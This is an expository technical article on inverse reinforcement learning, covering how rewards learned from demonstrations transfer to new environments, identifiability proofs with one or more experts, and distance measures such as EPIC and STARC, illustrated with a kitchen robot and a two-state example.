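# How Well Learned Reward Functions Carry Over to New Tasks and Environments, and What Diverse Demonstrations Add

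## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what it means for it to transfer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing a task well, and infers a reward function that would explain what the person did. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state. A reinforcement learning program can use it as a goal, learning by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest total. The program can do this in a different environment from the one where the person gave the demonstrations. A learned reward transfers if the resulting behaviour there is good by the standard the demonstrator actually had.

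### One kitchen

Suppose a person teaches a robot to put cups away by guiding its arm through the task fifty times in her kitchen. Researchers usually describe such a setting as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the moment, including the positions of the arm and each cup and which cupboard doors are open. An action is something the robot can do next, such as closing the gripper. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. For example, closing the gripper nearly always lifts a dry cup, but a wet cup slips out one time in ten. The reward might be 1 for every cup that reaches the cupboard and −5 for every cup that breaks. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cup shelved ten steps from now is worth about a third as much as a cup shelved now.

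A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes with a bit of chance in it. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the average discounted total that it earns:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats from any state. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as defined in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), the learner is given a set of recorded trajectories and the decision process without its reward, and must find the reward that best explains the trajectories. Many methods narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features (cups in the cupboard, cups broken, noise made), so the learner only has to find the weights. In the application that first drew wide attention to IRL, researchers used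 this approach to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then taught a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres with the resulting reward.

### Why a reward should travel better than a copied policy

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to output whatever the demonstrator did in each state, without inferring the goal of the behaviour. If the cupboard is moved to the opposite wall, a cloned policy may well carry the cup to where the cupboard used to be. A reward for cups being in the cupboard needs no change, and the robot only has to find a new way to earn it.

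The founders of IRL hoped that learned rewards would transfer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced its first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, is likely to make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward still applies. If the new environment contains states that the old one lacked, someone has to extend the reward to cover them but need not replace it. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), adds that learned rewards could also transfer between different robots that face similar problems.

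The argument above applies to the demonstrator's own reward, but an IRL method returns a reward that fits the demonstrations, which may be a different one. The difference is easy to overlook because it does no harm in the original kitchen. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is enough for a robot that will stay in that kitchen, but it is a problem for anyone who plans to use the reward elsewhere, because the robot can perform very well in the original kitchen even if the learned reward is wrong.

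### Three ways to end up with the wrong reward

Critics of narrow demonstrations tend to argue that the learned reward fits the demonstrations but misses the task's abstract structure, meaning what the task is about. This argument contains three separate claims. Each needs its own evidence, and "abstract structure" means something slightly different in each.

One claim is ambiguity: many rewards explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards qualify. In the notation of The Gradient, let Pₐ be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and suppose the expert always takes action 1. The expert is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

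(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state when the expert's policy is followed from there, so the condition requires that taking a different action for one step never leads to better states on average. Every reward R that satisfies the condition is a valid answer, and together these rewards form the feasible set. The left-hand side of the condition depends on the dynamics, so a reward that satisfies it in the first kitchen can fail in a kitchen with different dynamics. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring rewards that separate the expert's action clearly from the next best one and that are zero in most states. These preferences are sensible, but the demonstrator's real reward need not satisfy them.

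*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a user who ranks three outcomes A, then B, then C, and a learner that infers A, then C, then B. Nobody notices the mistake as long as A is available. In the kitchen, A is the cupboard, B the counter and C the bin, so if the cupboard door jams, the learner will choose the bin over the counter. The learner missed the ranking of B and C, which a competent demonstrator never has to choose between while A is available. Part of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds a bonus for progress between states. When this bonus is included in a reward on states and actions, it can leave the best policy unchanged under one set of dynamics but change it under another.

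Overfitting is a separate problem. The demonstrations may in principle be enough to determine the reward, but the learner has fitted its function only to the states it has seen and must extrapolate to the rest. Arora and Doshi's 2018 version of the survey treats this as the problem of generalising to states and actions missing from the demonstrations, and to new starting points. If no demonstration includes a cup on the floor, the reward that a neural network gives to a cup on the floor is nearly arbitrary. A program that learns by trial and error will drop cups constantly in its first hours, and if that reward happens to be high, it will keep dropping them. The learner lacks a rule that still gives sensible rewards away from the demonstrator's path.

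The last claim concerns confounding. The demonstrator's cupboard is under the window, so "cup in the cupboard" and "cup near the window" are true at the same moments, and the learner may give weight to the window feature. That feature is spurious because it accompanies success without being part of the goal. The structure in question is whatever makes an outcome a success. Arora and Doshi say that the features given to an IRL method should cover the facets of the expert's reward and distinguish between them. A designer who supplies both "cupboard" and "window" has met the first requirement, but the data from this kitchen cannot help with the second.

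These categories overlap. Confounding is formally a kind of ambiguity, because the window reward and the cupboard reward both explain the behaviour. We separate the categories because they have different remedies. Fifty more demonstrations from unusual starting positions in the same kitchen could remove much of the overfitting, but they would not remove the confounding, because the window would still be in the same place.

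### Kinds of shift and kinds of diversity

A new setting can differ from the original in several ways. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) groups work on generalisation by which part of the decision process varies. The survey covers policies, but a similar grouping is useful for learned rewards.

The dynamics can change while everything else stays the same, as when the cups are heavier, the floor is slippery or a motor is weaker. The layout or starting state can also change, as when the cupboard is in a different place or the cups begin in the sink. In both cases the true reward stays the same, and a good learned reward should work without modification. If the goal changes to putting plates away, the cup reward ought to be wrong, and we can hope to reuse at most part of it, such as the penalty for breakage. Finally, the appearance or the body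 can change, with a new camera, different lighting or an arm with more joints. The true aim is then the same, but the learned function may receive inputs unlike any in its training, or inputs of the wrong shape. Real cases combine these changes. In the example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a service robot that must reach a target while avoiding hazards may face new floor plans, new limits on its actions and new safety conditions while its objective stays constant. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the common situation in which people demonstrate a behaviour in a simulator, because it is easy, but want it in the physical world.

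Shift is the difference between the source environment, where the demonstrations took place, and the target environment. Diversity is variation among the demonstrations, and it also comes in several kinds.

| What varies among the demonstrations | What stays the same | In the kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | The goal | The same job in five kitchens with different layouts or floors |
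| Starting situations | The goal and the dynamics | One kitchen, with cups that begin in the sink, on the floor or behind a pan |
| Tasks | Usually the environment | Cups, then plates, then cutlery |
| Demonstrators | The nominal task | Ten people, some of whom stack cups, hang them or leave half of them out |

Diversity of one kind does not always protect against the shift that resembles it. Varied starting situations show the learner states it would otherwise have to guess about, which can reduce overfitting. Varied environments can rule out rewards that fit in one kitchen but not in another. They can also expose coincidences like the window, unless the coincidence holds in every kitchen. Varied tasks help only a learner that can separate what the tasks share from what is particular to each. With varied demonstrators, a method that assumes a single reward behind all the recordings can do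 worse than it would with one demonstrator, because the people may have wanted different things.

None of these is the same as having more demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference precise for an idealised expert who usually picks better actions, with probabilities that reveal how much better they are. It measures how much the expert's policy in a given environment would change in response to any possible change in the reward. If the policy would change only slightly, the learner needs many demonstrations to determine that aspect of the reward, and if it would not change at all, no number of demonstrations from that environment is enough. Larian and colleagues reach the same conclusion for feedback in general, including a person's comparisons between two trajectories and corrections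 of a robot's attempt. Even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

An experiment that compares fifty demonstrations in one kitchen with two hundred and fifty across five kitchens changes both the number of demonstrations and the number of kitchens, so it cannot show which change helped. Comparing fifty demonstrations in one kitchen with fifty spread across five would isolate the effect of adding kitchens.

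### How to measure transfer

The most direct test of transfer is to freeze the learned reward, use it to train a new policy from scratch in the target environment, and score that policy by the true reward. The gap between its score and that of the best possible policy is called the suboptimality, or regret. Villin and colleagues use the largest regret across all the environments under consideration, so a reward that works in nine environments but fails badly in a tenth is rated poorly, whereas an average would partly hide that failure.

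Training a new policy from scratch can reveal faults in a learned reward that don't show in the policy trained alongside it. Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a simulated maze where a point has to travel around a wall to a goal, and then in a version with the wall moved so that policies from the first maze run straight into it. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19 in the first maze and −6.59 in the second. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial IRL, a method that trains a reward and a policy together, each in response to the other. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the first maze, about as well as the policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the frozen rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze, and −22.7 and −29.0 after the wall moved. The rewards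 were therefore already faulty in the first maze, most likely because they were accurate only along the routes the original policies took. Testing only the original policies would have missed this, while testing new policies only in the second maze would have suggested that moving the wall caused the failure. Rewards learned in the same study from numerical labels, or from comparisons between trajectories, worked well in both mazes, so the mazes were not too hard for the training procedure.

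If a retrained policy performs poorly, the reward may be wrong, or reinforcement learning may have failed to optimise a good reward. If the true reward is available, training a policy on it in the same target environment helps to tell these apart. Retraining can also give a false pass, since it only tests the reward in the environments chosen. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a three-by-three grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds, so retraining under that condition would not distinguish them. Under one reward, the middle row runs beside a cliff with a 4-point penalty. When the floor is slippery, the best policy for that reward takes the top row instead, even though that route earns one point less, while the best policy for the other reward does not.

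With physical robots there is seldom a true reward to score against, so researchers count successes, such as how many of fifty attempts put the cup in the cupboard. This count is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but it leaves out almost everything else the demonstrator cared about. A robot that puts every cup away but chips half of them gets a perfect score. Another substitute is the share of states in which the learned policy picks the demonstrator's action. Arora and Doshi object that a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing this percentage.

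The remaining approach compares the learned reward with the true one directly, without training any policy. Plain subtraction will not do. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that doubling a reward changes no behaviour but moves it a long way, whereas a tiny reward and its negative lie close together and rank all policies in opposite order. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It works on rewards R(s,a,s′) that may depend on the next state s′ as well, for which potential shaping is harmless in every environment. The first step strips the shaping out by replacing R(s,a,s′) with

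R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

where S and S′ are independently drawn random states and A is a random action. Any bonus that shaping had attached to s or s′ turns up in the averages with the opposite sign and cancels. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two stripped rewards over a chosen spread of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. The two grid rewards come out at 0.27, with no slippery floor needed to tell them apart.

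EPIC has a regret bound that holds even under unseen dynamics. Regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K grows when the transitions chosen for computing D underrepresent places that the best policies for the two rewards would visit. The bound is useful mainly when D is close to zero. At γ = 0.99, D is multiplied by 1,600K‖R‖, so the bound may be very weak even when D looks small.

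The measure can also fail because of which transitions are chosen. Gleave and colleagues made a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a higher-reward spot on the far side of the wall. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured along the expert's routes, 0.017 under random movement, and 0.397 under a mixture of the two, which gets round the wall and then wanders. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. A measurement can therefore suffer from the same narrow coverage as the learning it is supposed to check. Wider coverage has a drawback too. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's averages include transitions outside a learned reward's training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate, and proposes a distance, DARD, that takes the environment's dynamics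 into account.

The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues go further in that direction. They are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment, and they bound the worst-case regret from both below and above. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, against 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains a version in which a distance near 1 means opposite orderings and one near 0.5 means roughly unrelated rewards. Almost all pairs fall near 0.5, so a distance of 0.4 is poor. The drawback of the closer link to regret is that a STARC distance applies to only one set of dynamics. Predicting transfer requires computing it with the target environment's dynamics, and a good score for one kitchen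 doesn't guarantee a good score for the next. Estimates in continuous settings are also rough. For a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at about 0.9 when its correct distance is 0, although the ranking of the rewards was right.

A more basic obstacle outside simulation is that EPIC, DARD and STARC can measure how far a learned reward is from the true reward only if someone can write the true reward down. People mostly turn to IRL because they can't do that.

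## Proofs about what a perfectly observed expert reveals

Suppose a researcher knows an environment's dynamics and exactly how often a demonstrator chooses each action in each state. More observation of the same behavior could not then resolve any remaining uncertainty about the reward. Mathematicians and economists have shown that observing one environment leaves one unknown number for every state, and that adding a second environment often reduces this to a single constant that affects no decision.

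### A bonus that cancels out

The doubt comes from potential shaping. Take any function φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the places where the action may lead. At each step the agent gives up the potential of the state it is in and receives the discounted potential of the state it reaches. Over a whole trajectory these changes add up to

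(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −φ(s₀) is left. That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

A world with two states, A and B, shows why this is harmless and how it can become harmful. Each step in B earns a reward of 1 and each step in A earns 0, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Let φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = 10.

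| State and action | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| A, action 2 | A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B, action 1 | A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| B, action 2 | B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Under the true reward, the best plan for an agent in A is to take action 1 and then stay in B, which earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The same plan is also best under the shaped reward, where it earns 9 immediately and nothing afterwards. An observer watching the agent in this world therefore could not tell which of the two rewards it was following.

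Suppose the two actions in A are swapped, so that action 1 stays there and action 2 moves to B. The shaped reward still gives 9 for action 1 in A, so an agent that starts in A repeats action 1 forever. Its total shaped reward is 90, but its total true reward is 0, when it could have been 9. An agent that starts in B accepts the −9 for leaving in order to reach A and collect the repeated shaped reward of 9. Its total true reward is 1 instead of 10.

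The swap does harm because the table attaches the bonus to action 1, when the bonus was really for arriving in B. A reward on (s,a,s′) could attach it to the arrival, which would prevent the harm. But the learner can't infer that reward from the demonstrations. Action 1 never leads from A back to A in the original world, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward for that transition.

### One unknown number per state

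To get exact results, most of the proofs assume an entropy-regularised expert. This demonstrator maximises the discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the actions. Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then continuing in this way, and V(s) the value of being in s. The expert's choice probabilities are

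π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )

The ratio of two actions' probabilities therefore shows how much better one action is than the other. In the two-state world with λ = 1, the expert in A moves to B 71% of the time, so the odds of moving are 2.46 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.46 is 0.9, which is the value gap of 1 between B and A, discounted by one step.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determined exactly which rewards produce a given set of probabilities. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward gives those values and the observed behaviour:

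f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

v can be chosen freely, so the expert's behaviour leaves |S| numbers undetermined, where |S| is the number of states. Counting gives the same result, since a reward on states and actions has |S| × |A| entries, while the probabilities in each state must sum to 1 and so supply only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent facts. In the two-state world, four unknown rewards and two observed facts leave two free numbers. Any two rewards of this form differ by a shaping term, so potential shaping is the only ambiguity for such an expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to general states and actions, including continuous ones, and adds that the reward is also completely undetermined wherever the expert never goes.

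Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which is highest for the actions the expert took most often in each state. It explains the demonstrations perfectly, but an agent trained on it elsewhere will tend to reproduce the expert's old actions, which is roughly what behaviour cloning does. Fitting a reward therefore does not by itself secure the advantage over cloning that Ng and Russell hoped for. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that this reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the original environment, even though it reveals little about what the expert wants.

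### What a second environment adds

A demonstration by the same expert in the swapped world rules out the shaped reward from the table. The expert still prefers B, so it now takes action 2 in A 71% of the time. An expert following the shaped reward would take action 2 there less than once in ten billion choices.

It also rules out every milder version. Suppose a reward differs from the true one by shaping with potential φ in the original world and with potential ψ in the swapped one. Actions in B have the same effects in both worlds, so comparing the entries for B gives φ(A) = ψ(A) and φ(B) = ψ(B). For action 1 in A, the original world requires a change of 0.9φ(B) − φ(A) and the swapped world a change of 0.9φ(A) − φ(A). These are equal only if φ(A) = φ(B). A constant potential adds the same amount to every reward, so the two demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant, which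 changes no decision.

This argument depends on the expert sometimes choosing worse actions. A perfect optimiser, which always takes the best action, would rule out much less. With φ(A) = 0, its demonstration in the swapped world excludes only values of φ(B) above about 0.91 or below about −1.11, because values in between don't change which action is best.

Cao and colleagues proved the general version, in which the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant if no pair of potentials, other than constants, produces the same change of reward in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure case. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second gives the same result, the demonstrations can't reveal the shaping.

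Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments. For each action, place two blocks side by side,

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the results for all actions. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each potential in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that the columns are independent apart from the one unavoidable relation that constants create. For the two-state world and its swapped version, the rank is 3, as required.

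This condition is easy to meet in unstructured environments. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which a move sometimes goes to a random neighbouring square. Two versions of the grid that differed only in how often this happened (noise settings of 0.2 and 0.4) were enough to recover the reward. In the kitchen example, the robot might need only a second kitchen with the same layout and a more slippery floor.

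In practice, meeting the rank condition is not enough, because it can hold only barely. Cao and colleagues note that when two environments are nearly indistinguishable, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Noise in the estimated dynamics can also raise the rank of a matrix that truly falls short, so the condition appears to hold when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If the estimated tables are within ε of the true ones, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix should exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With a limited number of demonstrations, it is more useful to know how different the environments are, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure by principal angles in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

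Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Shaping offsets a gain now with a loss later, and the two no longer cancel under a different discount factor. The condition is that the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1, which holds in the two-state world. But the researcher has to know both discount factors, and the choices alone don't reveal them. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from the payoffs without restrictions on preferences.

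### What no number of environments can settle

Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of both the agent and the rest of the state. This holds even if that part behaves differently in each environment.

If every demonstration kitchen has a ceiling lamp on a timer, a learned reward could wrongly include 5 extra points whenever the lamp is on. The robot collects these points whatever it does, so they don't change its behaviour in any of these kitchens, however many there are. The error is harmless as long as lamps stay on timers. But in a kitchen where the robot can reach the switch, it may neglect the cups to keep the lamp on. One demonstration in such a kitchen would be more informative than any number in kitchens with timers.

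Many practical problems contain variables like this, including weather, customer demand and stock prices, so full identification is often impossible. It is necessary only if the reward must work under every possible dynamics, and Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for a particular target. Every reward that fits the first two experts will produce an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if an expert demonstrating there would reveal nothing further about the reward. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly |S|. Checking this requires the target's dynamics but no demonstrations in the target environment.

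They tested this in a grid where wind, blowing in one of four directions at random, pushes the agent an extra square. The reward is never identifiable, because the agent can't influence the wind. But after four experts with different wind distributions, more experts added nothing, and the recovered reward produced optimal policies under new wind distributions. The researchers conjecture that four experts were enough because there are four wind directions. A model of a firm's investment decisions, in which the firm faces productivity shocks it can't control, gave a similar result. Two versions, with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The condition for transfer still held for a third version with a volatility of 0.6.

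The choice of environments therefore matters more than their number. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes a perfect optimiser, and they separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is a difference in units, like paying someone in cents instead of dollars, and no experiment can or needs to remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises when the expert never faced a choice that would distinguish between the possible rewards, and the right set of environments removes it. Larian and colleagues study the same problem for a teacher who selects the environments.

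Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly a learner can identify a reward when it can also change the task. They split the reward into an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy while driving, and a known part that belongs to the task, such as points for parking. The learner builds a world where the person can stay in a state s or leave for a reference state worth 0, then adds a known bonus to s. If the person stays, the hidden reward for s plus the bonus is at least 0, and if the person leaves, it is at most 0. Each choice halves the range of possible values, and the learner can search all the states in parallel. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate each of them to within about 0.001.

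This guarantee no longer holds when someone else sets the tasks, because the same tasks may repeat forever and reveal nothing new. But the learner can then copy what it saw. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of tasks in which the learner does worse than the person would by more than a tolerated loss ε is at most of the order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values. The learner can therefore stop making serious mistakes without ever identifying the reward.

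### Restricting the reward instead

Both papers assume that the hidden reward depends only on the state. This assumption is the main alternative to diverse demonstrations, since it can remove the ambiguity with a single environment. Shaping normally adds different amounts to the reward for different actions, because they lead to different states. A reward that depends only on the state can't vary with the action, so it can only contain shaping from potentials whose expected next value is the same for every action in a given state.

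In the two-state world, this leaves only constant potentials, so one expert is enough. The expert moves from A to B with log-odds of 0.9, which means B's long-run value is 1 higher than A's. The formula of Cao and colleagues then correctly gives a reward 1 higher in B than in A. In general, one expert identifies a state-only reward exactly when the actions differ enough in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the same rank condition as for two discount factors.

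The restriction is partly testable. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's log-odds of ending up in B must be the same whether it starts in A or in B. Suppose the expert moves from A to B 71% of the time but stays in B 90% of the time. No state-only reward explains both figures. One possible explanation is that moving takes effort. Cao and colleagues prove that, when a check of this kind covers all states and actions, a state-only reward can explain the behaviour if and only if the resulting system of equations has a solution.

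Passing the test does not show that the restriction is true, though. A person might really enjoy pressing button 1 in A, with the tastes in the shaped column of the table. In the original world, she would behave exactly like someone who likes being in B. A learner restricted to state-only rewards would confidently conclude that she likes B, and would mispredict her behaviour once the buttons were swapped. Watching her in the swapped world would expose the mistake, since she would keep pressing button 1. Diverse environments are therefore useful even to someone who plans to rely on the restriction, because they can refute it.

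Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), made the state-only restriction popular. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to fool it. The discriminator scores each step by

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward that the learner keeps and h is there to absorb any shaping. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, training reaches its optimum and the environment is "decomposable". To satisfy this last condition, every two states must be connected by a chain in which neighbours can both follow from some common state in one step. A game with strictly alternating turns fails it: adding c to the reward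 on one player's turns and subtracting c/γ on the other's changes no decision.

In a small random environment with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and worked perfectly under new dynamics, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action did little better than random behaviour. In a second test, a point had to travel through a maze, going around the left side of a wall during training and the right side afterwards. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently, because the others had learned to reward the old route, which was now blocked. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact ant and 315.5 for one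 trained on the true reward.

These results were important evidence that a learned reward could survive a change that ruins a copied policy, but the ant reached only about two fifths of the achievable score. The restriction also hurt performance without transfer on half-cheetah, a simulated running task, where the state-only version scored 891.9 against 1,839.8 for the unrestricted one. The differences on three other tasks were much smaller. The maze result looks less secure because Gleave and colleagues found, in a similar maze, that new policies trained on frozen adversarial rewards failed even before the wall moved.

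The theory also needed correcting. Cao and colleagues observe that an environment with only one action can be decomposable, even though watching an expert there reveals nothing about the reward. They show that decomposability is the right condition if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has enough distinct actions for the number of states they can lead to. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes decomposable environments in which the method fails, and instead proposes a requirement on the rank of the transition matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large environments meet this requirement naturally. But the rank requirement seems unable to replace the exact test, because it concerns a single transition matrix, while the exact test depends on how the actions differ from one another.

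A designer can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features, which allows it to depend on actions. In the investment model above, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm cares about output, the capital it has left and the amount it invests. Observing the expert in two environments was enough to identify the three weights exactly, despite the uncontrollable shocks, because no combination of these features can reproduce a bonus for the shock. Similarly, the kitchen robot would not learn a mistaken reward for the lamp if "lamp on" were not among its features. But the proof takes the list of features as given, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the person cares about something that isn't on the list.

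On this evidence, a state-only reward is a reasonable choice when the goal is an outcome, like cups in the cupboard, and how it is achieved hardly matters. It is a poor choice when effort, noise or gentleness matters but isn't recorded in the state.

### Economists met the same problem first

Economists have long inferred people's payoffs from sequences of decisions, such as a bus company's decisions about when to replace its engines. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always picks the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random part that the researcher can't see. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that with the usual distribution for this random part, the model is mathematically identical to the entropy-regularised expert. It also has the same ambiguity, which economists usually address by fixing the payoff of one action in advance, often at zero.

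Economists study transfer through counterfactuals, which are predictions of how people would act under a new policy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which of these predictions the data support. Without further assumptions, researchers can predict behaviour after payoffs change by a known amount or after an option disappears. In general they cannot predict behaviour after the dynamics change, which is the case that matters most for moving a reward between environments. Restricting the form of the payoffs can make such predictions possible, if the restrictions are correct.

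A model of whether American landowners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero because the data did not determine them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a direct measure of the long-run value of owning a field, the quantity v(s) that behaviour alone does not determine. With these prices, they could test the assumption that the costs were zero, and they rejected it. The original and corrected models agreed on how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns, but predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

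*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives the general rule. Fixing a payoff at zero is harmless if it only selects one label for a set of equivalent answers and the prediction is the same for every answer in the set. If the prediction varies within the set, any single figure comes from the researcher's choice of label, not from the model.

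## Proofs for a limited number of demonstrations

The identification results above assume that the expert's exact choice probabilities are known, for example that the expert moves from A to B 71% of the time. A researcher with 200 recorded choices has only an estimate, perhaps 68% or 74%, and can at best find a reward under which the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal. The rank condition either holds or fails, so it does not limit how far such a reward can be from the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built an example in which the condition holds but the exact opposite of the true reward fits the experts almost perfectly.

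### When the opposite reward fits

The example keeps the true reward (1 in B, 0 in A), γ and λ of the earlier two-state world and changes only the dynamics. In the first source environment, every action in either state leads to A 75% of the time. In the second, every action leads to A 25% of the time, except that action 1 in A does so slightly more often, say 26%. Suppose the learner infers a reward of −1 in B and 0 in A.

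In the first environment, the expert's choices have no effect on where it goes, so it takes each action half the time. An expert who hated B would do the same, so the reversed reward fits perfectly. In the second environment, the expert has a slight reason to avoid action 1 in A. It takes action 2 there 50.2% of the time, while an expert who hated B would take it 49.8% of the time. The gap between these figures reaches two standard errors only after nearly 50,000 recorded choices in A. If action 1 led to A 25.5% of the time instead of 26%, reaching two standard errors would take four times as many choices. But the rank condition holds in both cases, as it would for any difference above zero.

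The mistake becomes expensive in a third environment, where B is permanent and an agent in A can stay with action 1 or move to B with action 2. The true expert would move 79% of the time. An agent trained on the reversed reward moves 4% of the time and loses 4.81, averaged over the two starting states. Agents that start in B lose nothing, since they can't leave, so those that start in A lose about 9.6 out of a possible 15.5. (These totals include the model's bonus for varied choices. The paper's printed formula puts the choice between staying and leaving in B, which would give a loss of only about 1.1, but the published figure matches the version described here.)

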